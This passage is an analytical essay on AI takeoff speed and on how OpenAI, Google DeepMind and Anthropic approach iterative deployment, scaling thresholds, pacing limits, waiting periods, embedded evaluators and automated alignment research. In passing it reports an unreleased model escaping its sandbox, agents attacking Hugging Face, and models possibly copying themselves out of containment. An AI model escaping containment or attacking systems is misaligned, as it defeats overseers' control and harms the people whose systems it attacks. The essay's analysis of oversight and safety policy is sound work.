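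OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions of a model it had already trained. In iterative deployment, which Altman set out in 2023, each release is instead a new and stronger model, and the company learns from it before releasing the next. Altman wanted to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which people have no experience with weaker systems before the first powerful one arrives. He thought a gradual transition would let people try the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulation "while the stakes are relatively low".

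By 2025, OpenAI had based this policy on the view that AI progress is continuous. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* described the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". The company said it had previously expected AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, and had therefore treated GPT-2 with more caution than such a weak model seemed to need. It argued that if progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

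Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI when it released GPT-2 and later led its policy research, disputed this history. He argued that GPT-2's release was already iterative deployment, and that none of the caution came from thinking AGI would be discontinuous (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The 2019 announcement supports him, since OpenAI justified its caution by the risk of misuse and didn't mention a sudden arrival of AGI. Brundage feared that the new account would shift the burden of proof, so that the company would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

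Continuity alone doesn't make learning from releases easy. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would always be so similar. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, warned that the public might meet harmful capabilities before anyone had fully dealt with them. OpenAI's partial answer is that when risks become unacceptable, it may test models in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users or release only the technologies that a model has developed.

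MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, one critic's personal reply to the company, raises a more basic problem. The critic reasonably suspects that OpenAI is treating "continuous" as if it meant "slow and gradual". OpenAI expected AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and thought the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s. Even if that change followed a smooth curve, it might leave people very little time to learn from each stage.

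OpenAI's later statements contain the same tension. In June 2025 Altman wrote in the blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He called researchers' use of AI to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", as Kahn (2025) reports in *Past the event horizon?*. That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted that daily life would still feel surprisingly constant despite rapid progress, but also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. Altman has since said that takeoff will be faster than he originally thought, which he finds "stressful and anxiety-inducing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*.

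### What Google DeepMind's plan assumes

Google DeepMind is more precise about the continuity it relies on. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but not necessarily over time. They think an intelligence explosion is possible, but in that case these inputs would surge, and a small increase in inputs would still bring only a small increase in ability.

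The plan to build early and release step by step can cope with sudden improvements in a model, as long as the model doesn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. The improvements must also be rare enough for the company to deal with each one at reasonable expense. And they must affect narrow skills, because a model that suddenly excels at one part of a dangerous task may still fail at the rest.

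Shah and colleagues consider the evidence for continuity fairly robust. In one study they cite, researchers predicted models' overall scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points, even for models trained with ten times as much computing power. Scores on individual tasks are less predictable, but when they searched the literature, they found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% accuracy in one step. In the two cases they describe, the newer model used roughly ten or more times as much computing power as the older one.

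An error of 20 points matters because it could be the difference between a model completing a dangerous task 40% of the time and 60% of the time. The evidence also comes from limited increases in scale. At fourfold growth a year, computing power takes about 20 months to increase tenfold, whereas the full catch-up in the overhang example is a 64-fold increase in one step. Even if capabilities grow smoothly with computing power, they could jump after a pause because computing power itself would have jumped.

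If the continuity assumption fails, the plan loses its main way of finding mistakes. Google DeepMind plans to test its methods on each generation of models and prepare for the abilities it can foresee over the next few increases in scale. For example, it could strengthen containment before models can copy themselves out of its computers. After a large jump in capability, a model might be able to copy itself out before the stronger containment was ready. The company would then need safeguards that work on systems of almost any capability, which the plan doesn't attempt to provide.

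Wider safety margins would help with moderate surprises. But Shah and colleagues think that the less predictable progress becomes, the more burdensome these margins get, until adequate protection is no longer practical. If a new approach to AI replaced current methods, they would have to rethink the plan fundamentally. And if progress is continuous but extremely fast, they expect to need AI to do much of the safety work, because people couldn't react in time.

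Shah and colleagues value iterative deployment because a model's many users are likely to discover abilities that its developer has missed. But they warn that someone outside the company might find a technique that makes an already released model much more capable, suddenly giving its users abilities that nobody had tested for safety. This could happen even if each new model is only a small step up from the last.

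### OpenAI's demand for chips

In February 2024, a year after Altman wrote about compute overhangs, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for chip production. Obsolete didn't expect him to raise anything like the full sum, but argued that even the attempt contradicted his own case. If it is better for AGI to arrive before computing power becomes abundant, it makes little sense to rush to produce more chips. Cheaper chips would speed up AI without necessarily improving anyone's understanding of it. OpenAI has continued to expand its computing power, and its strategy now includes designing its own chips, as Friar describes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*.

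A defender of OpenAI could reply that an overhang is unused computing power. If developers use each new chip as soon as it is made, capabilities rise steadily and no surplus builds up to cause a sudden jump.

This reply supports the claim that a takeoff would be continuous, but not that it would be slow. If extra chips made the largest training run grow eightfold a year instead of fourfold, it would reach 64 times its starting size in two years instead of three, and researchers would have a third less time to study the models along the way. Chips already in use can also speed up a takeoff, because a company with AI good enough to do research could switch chips from serving customers to running automated researchers.

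Pachocki gives a different reason for OpenAI's demand for chips. Around 2017, he writes, the company concluded that progress in AI comes mainly from greater computing power. It sought far more than it had planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. This reason could justify buying chips if OpenAI is more careful than its rivals, but any company that trusts itself more than its competitors could argue the same. Pachocki's reason also has nothing to do with slowing takeoff. Altman's overhang argument is therefore better as a warning about long pauses that end suddenly than as a defence of OpenAI's investments.

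### Releases and rivals

Releasing a model can help society adapt, but it can also encourage competitors to move faster. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in 2023, when it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment. It promised to change its plans significantly if the harms came to outweigh the benefits.

Alexander thought OpenAI's releases had already sped up its rivals without giving it a lasting lead. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, and little-known startups had their own image generators within months of DALL-E. If a company's lead disappears this quickly, it can't build up a two-year lead to use when AGI is near. Each success also attracts new developers, which undermines the premise that building early keeps their number small.

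Alexander added that the argument for gradual release doesn't justify fast release. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one model, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February and was about to announce GPT-4. Alexander believed nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these.

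One reply is that rivals would have built similar models anyway. If so, a company that holds back may only give the public a bigger change to adjust to when someone else releases one. The replication of GPT-2 offers some support for this reply. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, though it had not yet released the full version. But OpenAI had already published a paper about GPT-2 and shown what it could do, so the replications are weak evidence of how fast rivals would have moved if the company had kept quiet.

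GPT-2's release also provides some evidence that developers can coordinate. By that August, no one had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2, and Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also adopted staged release. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It was probably easier then than it is now, because companies did not yet earn much money from language models.

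### Models that companies keep to themselves

Iterative deployment prepares society only for the models that companies release. The Decoder reports that Altman has suggested OpenAI has models beyond those available to the public, and that he thinks the technology it uses internally is speeding up its research. The public could therefore see gradual releases during the kind of hidden acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe.

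This problem gets worse as takeoff gets faster. Suppose a company uses each model internally for six months before releasing it. In the earlier example of a five-year takeoff with ten generations, the public would be one generation behind. In the six-month takeoff, the company would have gone through all ten generations before the public saw the first.

Building in steps still has some benefits when a company keeps its models internal. AI Impacts points out that much safety research needs access to powerful models but not their wide release, so a company could share unreleased models with outside safety researchers. Demonstrations of frightening abilities could also give governments some warning. But people need to use the models for most of the public's adjustment to happen, and a small group of researchers may miss things that millions of users would find.

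Releasing models sooner would narrow the gap but leave the company less time to test them. The alternative is to build their successors more slowly, which Pachocki came to support in 2026.

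## The case for limiting how fast AI improves AI

A company that slows its AI development risks falling behind its rivals. The leading developers therefore began by promising to take extra precautions, or stop, if their models became dangerous enough. In 2026, as AI took over more of the work of building AI, some of their leaders began to argue for limits on the pace of development.

They argue that people can partly choose how fast a takeoff goes. If AI research speeds up because each new model helps to build the next, developers can decide how soon to use a new model for that work and how thoroughly to check it first. Meanwhile, they can keep building and selling AI. This kind of limit targets the feedback loop that Good described and leaves the rest of AI progress mostly alone.

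### What the companies' thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats automated AI research as a danger partly because it could make other dangers arrive sooner, such as AI that helps people make weapons. The company reaches the policy's threshold for automated research if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

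Doubling the speed of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. Suppose in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so a company that achieved that in one year would have doubled its speed. Doubling researchers' output might not be enough, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily bring twice as much progress. The company must also believe that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change, and that the trend will probably lead to even greater acceleration.

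OpenAI's highest threshold was further off. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "critical" level if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produced generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. A lower level, which required tighter security, applied once a model helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

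The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for models that had substantially accelerated AI progress and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost. It called for stronger protection against theft at both levels. The company also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of such models, which matters because automated research happens before any release.

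OpenAI set the higher threshold, a fivefold acceleration, and promised to halt if it was reached. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration, with no promise to halt. At that point, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks for misalignment, and published reports that outsiders review.

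One of Anthropic's plans was to get better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after a comparison using its safeguards against biological weapons.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says that at the same threshold, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves, and that no insider, including the chief executive, and no outside team, even a state-backed one, could cause one by using or stealing them. But the company writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

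According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. As late as 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

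Anthropic dropped this commitment with version 3.0, in February 2026. It argued that if one developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The other two companies had already allowed for this problem in 2025. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on what others did.

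The reasoning is sound if rivals would carry on, but acting on it makes the promise much less valuable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commitment that a company drops under intense competition gives little protection in a fast takeoff, when competition is likely to be most intense.

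Anthropic kept a narrower commitment. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It can end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It may seldom have such a lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei believes the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it would decide when.

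### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's filing to investors changed. In late October 2026, the company warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened. In the third version, on 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

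METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had already examined a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

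A factor of 1.97 is practically as dangerous as a factor of 2. A bigger problem than the exact threshold is that test results show progress only after the research behind it is finished. If it takes three months to recognise an acceleration, a company in the six-month takeoff described earlier would go through five generations of models before it reacted. Anthropic's policy reduces this problem by letting the company act on what it expects, but outsiders can't easily check those expectations. METR lists forecasts about future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions.

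### How the companies came to favour pacing

A limit on pace doesn't require anyone to notice a threshold in time, but rivals do have to accept it. Anthropic's June report on AI that builds itself focused on this difficulty. It argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and Anthropic expected to do so itself if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would achieve much less because it would mainly change who was in front.

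Anyone who offers to slow down if everyone else does can continue at the same speed until the others agree. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't consider the report a genuine call to slow down and believed Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a mechanism to slow AI development. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the verification methods that Anthropic's report had described as missing, so that a slowdown would be possible.

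Pachocki's essay followed in September. He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and thought policies such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's should then become mandatory conditions for further development, enforceable by independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

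The same essay explains that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Two days later, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported both the company's progress and its chief scientist's hopes for a slowdown. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026; roughly, "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us"), calls this a contradiction. It argues that when someone says both that their own company must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first will happen.

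The two positions are compatible, since a lab can support a limit on all labs without wanting to be the only one that follows it. But the commentary may be right about what happens in practice, because Pachocki's reasoning gives OpenAI grounds to continue until a rule binds its rivals.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days after Pachocki's essay. Amodei called for a slowdown because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when people proposed one, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. OpenAI's defenders had used this argument for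 saving a lead until late to justify going fast. Amodei accepted the argument and concluded that it was now time to use the lead.

The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, so this step needs government support.
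- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman backed the proposal. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", he replied, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Shortly before the essay appeared, he had told OpenAI's staff that the company might pace its development, perhaps with other laboratories, though some might refuse. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that he added, in posts on 14 September, that progress would remain fast, but slower than it could be, because safety measures have significant costs. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also welcomed a deliberate pace. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, supported Amodei's call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December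 2026).

They differed, though, on the government's role. Altman thought companies should first do what they could by themselves and would need government help mainly with international coordination. Amodei also wanted government help with coordination between companies at home, and by November he was asking Congress for a law.

### From proposals to law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says such a law should include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

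The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's hostile review of the plan, a government agency would set capability thresholds and could block a model that crossed one without matching safeguards. This would restore something like the commitment Anthropic dropped in February, but for every frontier company, so the careful ones would no longer fall behind by keeping it.

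Companies can easily satisfy rules about assessments on paper. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that a legal requirement for risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to evade it. He points out that Anthropic itself already has a separate safety framework for California's AI law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Testing has the same weakness unless someone has the power to act on a bad result.

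OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as a starting point for a shared measure.

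Amodei's speed limit restricts how quickly a new model can contribute to its successors, while OpenAI's proposal restricts how far ahead of people AI may get. OpenAI's limit would still apply if AI progress sped up for some reason other than automated research. But it requires a measure of capability that everyone trusts, whereas Amodei's requires little more than dates and a record of who used which model. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI gave no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

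### The waiting period

The waiting period is the most specific of the 2026 proposals. Under the rule Anthropic adopted in November, it waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend.

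Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction under control. Yudkowsky had used the same chain reaction to explain why self-improvement might suddenly take off. The wait sets a minimum length for each turn of the loop, in which a new model helps build its successor. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four turns a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26.

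A fixed wait also has the advantage of slowing AI development only slightly when new generations are far apart and more as they arrive faster. If a new generation arrives every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the interval by less than a tenth. If one arrives every 18 days, as in the six-month takeoff, the same wait would lengthen it by almost 80%.

During the wait, researchers can keep working with the models they already had, so the company loses only the extra help that the new one would have given. This makes the rule easy enough for a company to adopt alone, but it also means that progress could still be very fast if the older models were already good researchers. The rule also doesn't guarantee that anyone will study the new model during the 90 days.

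The exemption for safety work may be the hardest part to enforce. Pachocki cites reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kinds they prefer. Pachocki counts it as progress on alignment, but it was also essential to making the first AI assistants useful. Under a waiting period, a company could call such research safety work and use its newest model for it immediately. But removing the exemption would be worse, because it would keep the best model away from the research the delay is meant to help.

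A company could also get around the rule by training a series of slightly better models and deciding that none "advances the frontier" enough to count. Anthropic currently makes both judgments about itself. Tech Trenches objects that nobody has promised to check the 14 days, record which work used the new model, or publish that record. The blog quotes Amodei's second essay against him: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

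Amodei offers the sentence as a reason for legislation and calls the 14-day wait an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei thinks even a short wait is useful because it stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. That is true, but two weeks is little time to examine a model whose faults may take months to appear.

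### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problem of companies judging themselves. They would work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and calls embedding them the key to verifying any commitment about pace.

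Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. The White House has advocated similar steps for the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. But thezvi reports that the companies haven't given evaluators everything an employee would see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He still thinks letting evaluators in does good.

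METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic shows what partial access can achieve. METR worked with Anthropic's private data from August to October and published a conclusion less comfortable for the company than its own. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they can't evaluate it.

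This arrangement is much better than relying on a company's word, but the evaluator still depends on the company for access. An AI company can end a voluntary arrangement, which a bank can't do with its supervisor. A law would remove that dependence. It could also have evaluators decide which work counts as safety research under the waiting period. They would be well placed to do so because they can see which model a research team is using. Tech Trenches acknowledges that Amodei's essay suggests an evaluator could make this judgment.

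### What the companies have delayed

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The company says it did this to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no security or safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

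According to The Straits Times, the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company also postponed full internal use of one frontier model. This may matter more for takeoff speed than a late product, since models speed up research through internal use. Separately, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

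Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it is longer than the 14-day wait. But Anthropic had released two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so it postponed only future products. An earlier delay was longer. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back its model Mythos from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

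OpenAI slowed down first. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Two days later, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI was developing and releasing models more slowly because of concerns about security and alignment. OpenAI has since stated that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The August and September pauses may be one long slowdown or two separate ones.

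The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

OpenAI may have had another reason to slow down. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro service because demand for its new Astra model had left it short of computing power. Pausing a training run can free chips for paying customers, so a company that is short of chips gives up less by pausing. This doesn't show that the shortage caused the pause. The escape in August explains the first slowdown more directly, and OpenAI could have had both motives.

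Google did not visibly follow Anthropic and OpenAI. Freedom Bunker notes that it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". These releases don't show how fast Google is training its next models. But if Google keeps to its normal schedule while Hassabis supports pacing, Anthropic and OpenAI have less reason to extend their delays.

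### Who gains from the rules

Critics suspect that the companies want these rules because they would keep competitors out. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to regulate in its favour. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that when only companies with "armies of lawyers" can afford to comply, incumbents get to write the rules and shut others out. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion by selling shares, can easily pay for tests, evaluators and a three-month wait, while a newcomer approaching the frontier would face the same costs with far less money.

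The charge fits the plan's tests and audits better than its waiting period. Tests and audits have fixed costs, which weigh most heavily on small companies, while a waiting period mainly holds back whoever has the best model. If a law used Anthropic's wording, a newcomer whose model didn't advance the frontier could use that model for research immediately and might catch up while the leader waited. A company that wanted only to protect its position would have little reason to propose such a rule, although a leader might accept it if everyone near the front had to wait equally.

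Anthropic also has a direct reply. Its policy recommends that regulators avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily, and Amodei would apply the law only at or near the frontier. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause, even if they have followed the law. An industry seeking protection would normally want to block stricter state rules and reduce its liability.

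Anthropic seems to have asked for less in private. According to Tech Trenches, Politico revealed in October that the company had been promoting a draft bill to Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. Two days after Politico's report, an Anthropic policy lead announced that the company would revise the section on state law. The company may have changed its mind by the time of the November essay, or it may ask for more in public than it expects to get. The essay names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit, so the text of the next bill the company supports will be better evidence than either document.

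Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. An agency that can block models could favour particular companies or serve a government's political aims. The leaked draft protected against this better than the November plan because it required a judge's agreement. But a court that can act only when a disaster is imminent may be too slow for a fast takeoff.

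The rules look from China like an attempt to preserve the American lead. The Huxiu commentary argues that a country that slows down while behind will never catch up, and that international coordination, audits and mandatory standards would entrench the leaders' position in law. Amodei's plan partly supports this suspicion because it would combine cooperation on safety with continued restrictions on chip exports to China. He wants to preserve the American lead so that companies have time to be careful. Chinese developers have little reason to accept a limit on those terms unless they also fear losing control of AI.

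Other critics think the companies are after publicity. Tech Trenches lists warnings about dangerous AI going back to 2019 and finds that those in 2026 all came close to a product launch or a financial event. Anthropic published its June report three days after confidentially filing to sell shares, and Amodei's second essay came 11 days after trading began. The company had already listed the pretraining delay as a risk to investors in its October prospectus. The blog argues that after trading began, Anthropic presented the same delay as leadership on safety. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement.

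The timing is weaker evidence than it appears. Anthropic released models so often in 2026 that almost any statement would have fallen near a launch, and Tech Trenches accepts that it can't prove anyone planned the dates. It also notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic had wanted to use the delay to sell shares, it could have advertised the delay before the sale instead of listing it as a risk. The prospectus is also the best public evidence that the delay was real, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties.

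Tech Trenches makes a stronger point when it asks how anyone would know that the pause happened as described. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. An embedded evaluator could settle this by confirming when pretraining was due to start, when it did start and what the company fixed in between. Motives would then matter less, because a verified delay gives people the same extra time whether the company acted out of fear or for publicity.

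## The case for having AI do the safety research

Slowing AI down gives safety researchers more time. AI may be able to achieve the same thing by speeding up their research. The waiting period exempts safety work for this reason.

Anyone who expects a fast takeoff should spend safety money differently. Training new researchers is a good investment if takeoff is decades away or lasts for decades. But in the six-month takeoff described earlier, a student who enrolled on the first day would not finish training before it ended. Funders could instead buy computing power for automated researchers, or pay people to build the tests those researchers will need.

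Prices from two experiments at Anthropic show the difference in speed. One paid its human researchers $150 an hour, and the other spent about $22 an hour on each AI agent, including the chips. At those rates, $150,000 buys about six months of one person's full-time work, or about 6,800 hours of agents' work. A hundred agents working around the clock would complete those 6,800 hours in under three days. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a person's, but the agents would finish before the second generation of models arrived, while the person would finish as the takeoff ended.

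The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the general argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Building superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and in a fast takeoff that work may have to happen very quickly. Human researchers are slow and scarce. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. With one, people could do at least as well as human researchers would have done alone, but much faster. He also considers cases in which neither people nor an alignment MVP could do the work in time.

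### From Superalignment to the plans of 2026

OpenAI adopted this strategy in July 2023, five months after Altman's essay on short timelines and slow takeoff. It set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to align superintelligence. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to run many copies. Leike thought people alive today might never be able to align a system vastly smarter than themselves. He thought aligning the next generation of models would be much easier, and that those models could help align the generation after.

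OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. This amount was fixed and would not grow as the company bought more. If OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold a year, the whole pledge would equal 5% of the total after one year and just over 1% after two.

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had become a lower priority than products. People familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received close to 20%.

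Work on the strategy continued after the team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he worked on one of the two experiments mentioned above. At OpenAI, Sutskever's successor, Pachocki, now lists three priorities, and the first is to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but hasn't made this a priority, because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. OpenAI has thus broadened its 2023 plan for an AI that would research alignment into a 2026 plan for a general AI researcher, which could also speed up the takeoff that its alignment work is meant to make safe.

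Anthropic has similar plans. It argues that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. It may eventually have its model Claude align stronger successors directly. There may be little time to prepare. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

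People still direct the research. Fortune (2026) reports that people at OpenAI set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

### Weak models teaching stronger ones

If AI becomes much smarter than people, people will have to train it without always knowing which of its answers are right. Researchers can study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one, a test the Superalignment team introduced in 2023. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in April 2026, describes how they gave the problem to AI agents.

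Their teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, and their student had four billion. The task was to look at two chatbot replies and predict which one people would prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, with many mistakes, and the student learned from those labels. Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

Performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

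The "best score" is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best score is 80%, the gap is 20 percentage points. A student that recovers 23% of the gap is right 64.6% of the time, and one that recovers 97% is right 79.4% of the time.

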